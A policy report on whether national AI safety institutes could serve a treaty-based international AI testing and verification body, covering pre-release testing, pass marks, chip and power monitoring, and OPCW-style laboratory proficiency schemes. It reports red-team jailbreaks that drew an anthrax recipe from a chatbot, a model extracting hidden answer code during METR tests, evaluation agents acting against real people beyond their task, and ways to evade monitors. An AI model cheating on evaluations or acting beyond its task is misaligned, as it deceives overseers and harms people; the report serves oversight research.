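# National AI safety institutes as the basis of a treaty-based international testing body

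## What AI safety institutes are and what a treaty body would do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Other governments later set up their own, and ten members (nine countries and the European Union) now compare their methods in a voluntary network.

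No treaty governs the institutes' work, but pressure for firmer arrangements is growing. Twenty countries and the EU have called for measures to control the most advanced models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents, the Azerbaijani news agency Report wrote in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). If states ever sign a treaty that limits what AI developers may train or release, someone will have to check that they comply, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do for nuclear material. The institutes are natural candidates because they already employ people who test these models, but they have only some of what a treaty body would need.

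The British body began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now carries a newer name, which uses President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, "super intelligence". Most writing about the centre uses CAISI. In this report, "institute" covers all these bodies, whatever their official names.

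### How a test before release works

Neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to hand over a model, so testing depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before and after public release. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (2026), put the number of evaluations so far at more than 40, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had held similar agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), the new agreements meant that every major American developer was taking part. Participation is voluntary, as it is under the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that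 the White House finalised in August, which Stanciuc (2026) described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are holding it back. Testers can measure what the model is able to do with the safeguards off, and how much work it takes to get around them when they are on.

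In May 2026, reporters watched the British institute test a chatbot's safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts asked the chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team, the staff who act as attackers, had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Other tests measure ability directly. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 or so hours a skilled human hacker would need.

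The results then go to the developer, whose engineers try to close the gap and report back to the testers. The testers publish some of their findings. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from general release, the British institute had access and published its findings six days later. The institute also shares a good deal of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

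US administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The halt may not be total, since NIST still lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI didn't need the developer's permission to test it.

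For a treaty, the limits on testers' access matter as much as the access itself. Britain's AI Security Institute sees what companies choose to show it, and accounts of what that includes appear to conflict. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build the leading models, while the institute's website claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps companies explain some of their safety work but do not disclose how they train the models.

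An institute can also lose access to models. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* (2026) repeats press accounts that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. By mid-October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, the institute was testing the latest generation again, according to Britain's AI minister.

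The UK institute relies on companies' goodwill because it has no statutory powers to get access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, counts this among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law summarised the committee's proposals in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026). The institute would stay as it is, and a new regulator would work beside it. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would have the power to delay or forbid a release. The committee also wants an international convention. A treaty body would face the same choice about whether to separate testing, setting limits and enforcement, but with governments in place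 of companies.

### Staff and money

The British institute is the large one. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year and its technical staff as more than 100, with priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Those figures date from before the October 2026 budget, in which the government promised it an additional £120 million, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). (A larger number, £360 million, also circulates. It is the government's total backing and not a yearly sum.)

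CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), even though most of the leading developers are in the United States. Its last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

Even the richer institute has difficulty competing with AI companies on pay. Its staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at those companies to work there.

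The Network's ten members differ in kind as well as size, so a treaty body that relied on them all equally would be relying on very unequal organizations. When the members first met in 2024, France, Kenya and Australia had no official institute. France has since set up a national institute for AI evaluation, and Australia opened its own in 2026. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which has duties under the EU's AI Act that a purely scientific laboratory would not have, such as developing codes of practice for the developers of the largest models.

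### The Network

The network linking these institutes began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it and governments signed its founding document, a statement of intent. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, noted that the signatories set no specific goals or mechanism for working together. They wrote only that cooperation "may include" steps such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests jointly. Membership was also unsettled, as Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become founding members, while Kenya did.

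The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes its purpose as building shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do.

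The members' output so far fits that purpose. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agree on about good testing and questions still open between them, which the AI Security Institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). Later that year, around another meeting in Seoul, they completed their first guidance document, for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they plan to cover AI agents next, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own.

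None of this gives the Network any authority. It has no charter or treaty, and its members have no right to inspect laboratories or data centres in each other's countries. A member that ignored the guidance would break no obligation. Not all members want the Network to gain the power to enforce rules. The American centre's official mandate, as published by NIST, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST's account of the February agreement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the agency's reasons for taking part.

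China and India are not members, although The New York Times counted both among the countries with a similar institute. Their absence hardly matters for exchanging test methods, but a treaty on the most powerful models that left out China, one of the two leading AI powers, would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

Alongside the Network, pairs of allies tend to cooperate more closely. Britain has such arrangements with Australia and Canada, and neither would be open to a rival. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on what the newest models can do and to exchange staff later, under the memorandum announced in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October. According to their joint statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*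 (2026), they will explore running coordinated evaluations and intend to pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

### Treaties, verification and safeguards

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States join by consent, and many treaties let them leave after giving notice. A treaty normally binds governments, not companies, so a government that accepts a limit on AI training must pass new laws or use existing ones to make developers comply. If a company breaks the limit, the other parties to the treaty raise the matter with its government.

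Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. It usually begins with a declaration, a formal report in which the state lists the sites, materials or activities that the treaty covers. Inspectors check whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Completeness is harder to check because undeclared activities are missing from the list. Somebody then has to judge the evidence and, if it is bad enough, make a formal finding of non-compliance. Verification rarely yields certainty, but states want it to give them a good chance of catching a serious violation early enough to respond.

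IAEA safeguards are the best-known working example. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit to check the accounts against what they find, take samples for laboratory analysis, and install seals and cameras that stay in place between visits. The agency's staff report to its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, and the Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the United Nations Security Council. The inspectors' right of access comes from an agreement the state has already made, whereas testers of AI models depend on the developer's willingness to let them in.

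### An example treaty with two rules

Suppose that a group of states, including the United States and China, sign a short treaty on AI. It is invented, and it has two rules:

1. No one may start a training run above 10^27 FLOP without notice to the treaty body.
2. No one may release a model that fails an agreed test.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in training is a common measure of a model's size and cost. The EU's AI Act already attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^27 threshold here. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need almost 32,000 years to reach 10^27. A hundred thousand of them would need about four months at full speed, and longer in practice. So a training run covered by the first rule would occupy a very large data centre for a long time, and an inspector could look for that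 data centre.

The second rule is close to what the institutes do now. They have the staff and the methods, and they have tested models from all the big American developers. The Network's members have agreed on how to conduct and report a test, but they have no agreed pass mark for keeping a model off the market, and the British MPs found that Britain had yet to define its own thresholds. The institutes also test the models that developers send them, whereas a treaty body would have to know that the model it tested was the one on sale.

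The institutes have much less to offer on the first rule. To enforce it, the treaty body would need declarations of large training runs, a way to detect undeclared ones, and a right to enter data centres where it suspects them. If it found an undeclared run, someone would need the authority to declare that the state had violated the treaty, and the accused state would have to believe that the people who gathered the evidence were not working for its rivals. The institutes have tested finished or nearly finished models, by invitation and mostly in friendly countries, but they have no comparable experience of looking for a training run that a government wants to hide.

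## Testing a model for danger and checking that a state keeps its word

Suppose a company in one of the example treaty's member states gives a finished model to an AI safety institute. The institute's staff test it for several weeks and find that it can't do any of the dangerous tasks on the agreed list. This capability evaluation may be very good, but the treaty body wants to know whether the state has kept its promises, and much of what it needs to know can't be learned from the model.

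Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it to large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months. On their account, the treaty body would have to check four things:

1. The developer produced its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it declared.
2. Those models have the properties that the treaty requires.
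3. The data centres that the state declared did no other large-scale AI work.
4. The state has no hidden data centres, and no scattered chips that add up to one.

Even a perfect capability evaluation measures only the properties of the model submitted. It can't show whether the company submitted a weaker model than the one it sells, or used far more computation in training than it declared. It also can't show whether the same data centre, or a military laboratory at an unlisted site, trained another model that nobody mentioned.

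A state that wants to cheat needs to evade only one check, and it will pick the easiest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check works. Doubling an institute's testing budget would achieve very little if the treaty body still could not find hidden data centres.

### Why a pass mark is hard to set

The institutes are best at testing models, but even this gets harder once a treaty depends on the result. To apply the example treaty's release rule, somebody has to write down what a model must be unable to do.

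Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the new checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

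Under a treaty that banned any model that finished The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts, Mythos Preview would have been legal in April and illegal in May, under the same name. Results from only ten attempts also depend heavily on luck. A model with a true success rate of 60%, clearly over the limit, would still finish four or fewer attempts, and so avoid the ban, about one time in six. If the developer could ask for a second test, the chance of the model passing at least one of the two would be about 30%. More attempts would make the result more reliable, but they would take more time and money, and the parties would have to agree in advance on how many to run.

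The scoring rules can matter even more than the number of attempts. In June, METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and when it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

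Suppose a treaty set the limit at 100 hours. The model's home state could cite 11.3 hours and call the model safe, while a rival could cite 270 and demand a ban, and both figures would be real. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but stealing the answer takes skill too, possibly the kind that prompted the treaty. The states would have to agree on whether stolen answers count before anyone knew whose model the rule would hurt.

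METR's terms of access wouldn't suit a treaty body either. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and says it didn't change any conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

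Any test named in the treaty would soon be out of date. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models then beat that trend. The longest task in its standard set would take a human expert 12 hours, and by May the best models were completing nearly all of the long ones. To get a measurable result, AISI had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A harder test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). States often need years to amend a treaty, so they would probably have to let a technical committee change the test without a new round of ratification, which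 some of them would dislike.

Testing can also stop for a while. In August 2026 the British institute reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and needed until about the end of September to resume most of its evaluation work. Under the release rule, developers would have had to wait, unless the treaty let them release models untested or send them to another laboratory.

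### What a failed attempt proves

A model passes a safety test if it doesn't do something dangerous during the test. For several reasons, this is weak evidence that it can't.

Chance can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker can try far more than ten times. A limited test budget can have the same effect. On The Last Ones, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A government or a well-funded criminal group could spend more. A successful run need not be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) put the price of a typical one on Zero Energy at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Better software around the model, or a human to steer it, could also raise the scores.

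Sometimes a model fails a test because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested. The institute built another range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

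A successful attack is much better evidence, but only of what a model can do under the test's conditions. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But a set-up mistake gave the models more network access than the testers intended, there was no human security team to stop them, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that their safeguards were off. The institute still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about the models' skill, but a treaty body still wouldn't know whether the version on sale could break into a well-defended company.

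A test can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. States could still agree to treat a pass as good enough for release. That would be a political decision about how much risk to accept, and they should probably state this in the treaty.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

The two versions of Mythos Preview also show that a model's name doesn't identify its version, so a treaty body would have to compare the model it tested with the one customers use.

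Test results are easiest to check for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that make up a model) are public. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested the hacking abilities of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Anyone who doubts the results can test the same files.

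The leading American developers keep their models' parameters secret, and inspectors would learn little from questioning only the public product. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors from their questions or internet addresses and give them a different model. The inspectors would also miss any model that a company or an army used only internally.

Confidential computing might solve this. The developer and the tester each encrypt their material and release it only to a program that both have read. The chip runs only that program, then signs the result to confirm where it came from. This keeps the developer's parameters and the tester's questions secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using such protected hardware to check that the code and parameters under evaluation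 match those in deployment. The British institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions of the technology, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state.

### How long a large training run takes

At full speed, 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each would reach the example treaty's limit of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the run gets 40% of their full speed. The time needed is then

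10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

That would give inspectors more than nine months to notice the run. But with a million chips it would take 29 days, so a yearly inspection would probably come too late. The treaty body would have to visit the largest sites more often, or leave instruments there between visits.

A cheating state could also split a training run across several sites. A site with 5,000 chips would need almost 16 years to reach the limit alone, but twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips between them. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that breaks a ban on large runs to do something like this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Sending data between distant sites slows training, but engineers are getting better at training this way.

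Measurement errors add up in the same way. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% is far too little for a run above the limit. But if a state has twenty such sites, the unexplained work adds up to the capacity of another 100,000 chips. The treaty body would therefore have to do its accounts for the whole country.

### What random inspections can and cannot catch

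Suppose the treaty body can't afford to visit every site and picks some at random. If a state has declared N sites, d of them are in violation, and inspectors visit n, the chance that they visit at least one violator is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N. The fraction is the share of possible selections that miss every violator.

With 40 declared sites, 2 violators and 10 inspections, inspectors miss both violators only if both are among the 30 sites they don't visit. The chance of that is (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 56%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 44%. To raise that chance to 90%, inspectors would have to visit 27 of the 40 sites.

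If inspectors made a new random choice of ten sites every three months, they could fit three rounds into the 289-day run, and the chance of visiting a violator would rise to about 83%. But all of these figures assume that inspectors who reach a violator recognise the violation, which is far from certain because banned training and permitted work run on the same machines. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, a single round catches the state about 24% of the time.

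The chance is zero for sites that the state hasn't declared, because they aren't in N. Inspectors could visit all 40 declared sites every week and never reach an undeclared one. The treaty body needs other evidence to find these sites and a legal right to enter them.

### Other sources of evidence

Some of that evidence is available without the suspected state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, electricity use, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers. Data centres give off a lot of heat, and a sudden rise in chip imports is hard to explain if a country has declared only a few small sites. But the paper also describes a way round each method. A state could build underground and pump the waste heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power plant, or make do with older chips.

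Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could count the chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips there and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could start at once if states allowed it. It would miss smuggled chips, and it would also miss chips that left the factory before counting began unless states declared them honestly.

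Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they're doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

1. Security features inside the AI chips could record what the chips do. This would give the most complete view, but every party would have to trust the chips' makers, and states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.
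2. Taps on the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. The strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.
3. Sensors could measure power use and similar signals. Inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on computers they trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power.
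4. Whistleblower programmes could encourage and protect staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies could collect evidence by their usual means, though other states would find it hard to check.

The layers that rely on people need little preparation and have precedents elsewhere, but nobody knows how well they would work. A state may need only a few loyal accomplices to cheat, and the success of interviews depends on how well those people lie. Baker and colleagues believe all six layers are achievable, but think a determined state could probably get round the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

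Scher and Thiergart are about as cautious on the technology, and say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They are still hopeful about a treaty in the near future, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could limit the connections between chips. They could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but give the group only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry a chatbot's answers but would be too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart also think that engineers could develop one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and attach it to existing chips.

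Their optimism depends on states letting inspectors into the data centres that matter most to them. Without that access, the treaty body would have to fall back on satellites, customs records and informers. Even with it, the institutes' skill at testing models would be of little use for counting chips or inspecting cables.

### Reading a chip's power supply

Power monitoring has advanced quickly since those surveys. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors would find it hard to work out what a chip was doing from its power use if a state tried to fool them. Two experiments in 2026 give reason for more optimism, at least for a single chip.

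In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. An operator could fake the chip's own power readings, because they pass through software it controls, but the probe would belong to the inspectors. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran seventeen AI models, or did 25 other things, including sitting idle. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen before. Training stands out mainly because it regularly stops to update the model's parameters, which briefly lowers power use.

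They then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. Their software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had never seen that disguise before. The fourth used LoRA, a method that updates only a small part of a model, and hid the updates among ordinary inference. The software caught this one between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised that to at least 98%.

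Hiding the training also cut its speed by 28% to 69%. With the same losses, the 289-day run would take 402 to 942 days, giving inspectors much longer to find it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current only during permitted work and had software raise an alarm at anything else, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess how a state might cheat. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

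An operator can defeat this method by corrupting the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training, in 18 five-second windows, to the recordings that set the alarm level, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training. It gave no warning, and it still caught undisguised training, so an ordinary check would have suggested that it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip does while they make the recording.

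Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 had its own monitor and gave false alarms at Kimpson's rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. That figure is unreliable because the rate is based on one false alarm. In practice inspectors would look for alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has shown that this works. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the power use of a whole site, but it relies on simulated data for lack of real measurements. An institute could help fill this gap by testing the sensors in a large data centre in a friendly country while its own engineers try to fool them.

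The table shows which verification tasks the institutes can do now.

| Task | Can the institutes do it today? | What they have or lack |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what a developer's model can do | Yes, if the developer agrees | Tested methods, but no agreed pass mark or scoring rules |
| Test an open-weight model | Yes | The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together |
| Confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Only in pilots | Confidential computing, which Baker and colleagues think attackers could hack |
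| Check how much computation a declared training run used | No | No right to see training records or enter data centres |
| Check that a declared data centre did no other large training run | No | Power monitoring has worked on single chips, in experiments by outside researchers |
| Find undeclared data centres | No | Intelligence and customs agencies are better placed to do this |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers for a treaty | No | The methods need little preparation, but no treaty gives the institutes this job |

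## How national laboratories can serve an international inspectorate

A treaty body can use laboratories it doesn't own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends samples that need closer analysis to laboratories in its member states. The laboratories report which chemicals they found, and other people decide whether a state has broken the treaty. An AI treaty could use the safety institutes in the same way, provided that someone could test the institutes as strictly as the OPCW tests its laboratories.

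### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in a member state can apply to become a "designated laboratory". According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), it must:

1. hold accreditation under an international quality standard for the analysis of chemical warfare agents;
2. have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests;
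3. have performed successfully in its last three tests.

The OPCW runs two proficiency tests a year. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where chemists get six samples and have 15 days to identify any suspected chemical weapons compounds in them. The organisers know the right answers because they had the samples made.

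A laboratory passes if its latest three grades are three As, or two As and a B. A single C means failure, and the laboratory then needs three good results in a row to recover, which takes about a year and a half if it enters every test. Meanwhile, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation. Either way, the laboratory gets no more real samples, though it may do other work for the organisation. A laboratory that stops taking the tests also loses its designation, but in 2015 the OPCW began allowing exceptions for laboratories that had been busy with real samples.

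In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of which were suspended. Going by the published grades, those four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The total changes as laboratories join and leave. The OPCW (2019) counted 22 in 18 countries, and the OPCW (2024) counted 30 in 25.

The United States, Russia and China each have two laboratories on the list, and Iran has one. All seven have passing grades. In one of the 2023 tests, Livermore got a B while both Russian laboratories and the Iranian one got As. Nobody has to take a rival's competence on trust, because the laboratories all take the same tests and everyone can see the grades. But the tests don't show whether a laboratory will report its findings honestly. Many of those on the list belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so the OPCW also needs protection against a laboratory that knows the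 right answer and reports a different one.

### What happens to a sample

Most of that protection comes from how the OPCW handles samples. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state's people normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse it on the spot if they can. According to an OPCW poster from about 2014, the inspectors split each sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one as a reference, and the inspectors use two on site and set aside five in case they need another laboratory.

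The OPCW's Director-General picks at least two designated laboratories to analyse the samples, and the OPCW doesn't publish which ones it uses. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), drawing on her experience as head of a Turkish designated laboratory, describes in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* how the samples get new codes and travel with blanks and control samples. A blank contains none of the chemicals in question, and a control contains a chemical the OPCW already knows is there. To protect its government, a laboratory would have to work out which sample mattered, and the other laboratory would have to report the same false result.

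If a laboratory reports a nerve agent that isn't there, even by honest mistake, a state may be accused of a crime it didn't commit. In a 1998 note, the OPCW treated a false identification in a real sample as unsatisfactory work, just like a missed chemical. Using two laboratories reduces this risk as well. If each wrongly reported a banned chemical in one sample in 100, and their errors were independent, both would do so in one sample in 10,000.

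The OPCW's staff put the laboratories' results in the inspection report, along with details of the equipment and methods. The inspected state sees the report and can attach comments. The laboratories have finished their work by the time any doubts reach the Executive Council, on which member states sit. The Director-General informs the Council if doubts remain after he has asked the state to explain.

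### The nuclear laboratories

The IAEA has a similar arrangement, the Network of Analytical Laboratories. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for tiny particles of uranium and plutonium. The particles can show, for example, that a plant enriched uranium further than the state declared. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but shares the work with national laboratories it has approved. Before sending the cloths out, the IAEA hides where they came from.

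The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, relies on 16 radionuclide laboratories. Monitoring stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories re-examine suspicious filters. The organisation preparing for the treaty certifies the laboratories and tests them regularly. The main difference from the chemical system is that the treaty's annexes name the laboratories, so replacing one requires formally changing the annexes.

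An AI treaty would do better to copy the OPCW here. The American institute has had three names, Australia's opened only this year, and several others may change considerably before any treaty is in force. The treaty could set the conditions for approval and leave the list of approved institutes to the treaty body, which could then suspend an institute without every parliament having to ratify the change.

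### How to test the testers

When an AI safety institute reports that a model can't do something, nobody can check the report against a known answer. A proficiency test for institutes would therefore need a reference model whose abilities the organisers know because they built them in.

The treaty body could start with an open-weight model and teach it a harmless skill that no other model has, such as writing programs in an invented computer language. It could then train the model to hide this skill unless the user asks in a particular way. Each institute would receive three models, labelled only with codes:

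- Model A has the hidden skill.
- Model B has never learned it.
- Model C hasn't learned it either, but has learned to find the answers in a badly protected file.

An institute that finds nothing in Model A hasn't tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. One that reports the skill in Model B has reported a false positive. One that accepts Model C's high score hasn't read its own test records. The last error is realistic, because GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's tests.

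A planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training, so a good score wouldn't prove that an institute could find every dangerous ability. The organisers would also need new models for each round, because participants would discuss the old ones. Still, the exercise would give the treaty body a record of how often each institute is wrong, which it badly needs.

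Existing programmes with secret test material measure AI models, but the treaty body would also have to measure the people who run the tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes how NIST began testing models in July 2026 on data that it keeps from developers. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the American institute. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale says the data has to stay hidden because models learn tests that circulate widely.

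An international inspectorate would also need a trusted store of test questions. The OPCW keeps a database of chemical "fingerprints", which covered about 5,000 compounds at the time of the OPCW's poster. The OPCW's own laboratory and its designated laboratories supply the data, outside experts check it, and the Executive Council approves each addition. Under an AI treaty, institutes could write test tasks and experts from other countries could check them. But states would have to see the tasks to vote on them, and could then pass them to their own companies. The treaty's council could perhaps approve the rules for choosing tasks and leave the tasks to a small group sworn to secrecy.

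### What the institutes have tried together

The Network's members have already run three joint testing exercises. In the first, presented in San Francisco in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They looked at its academic knowledge, its ability to answer in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a text it was given.

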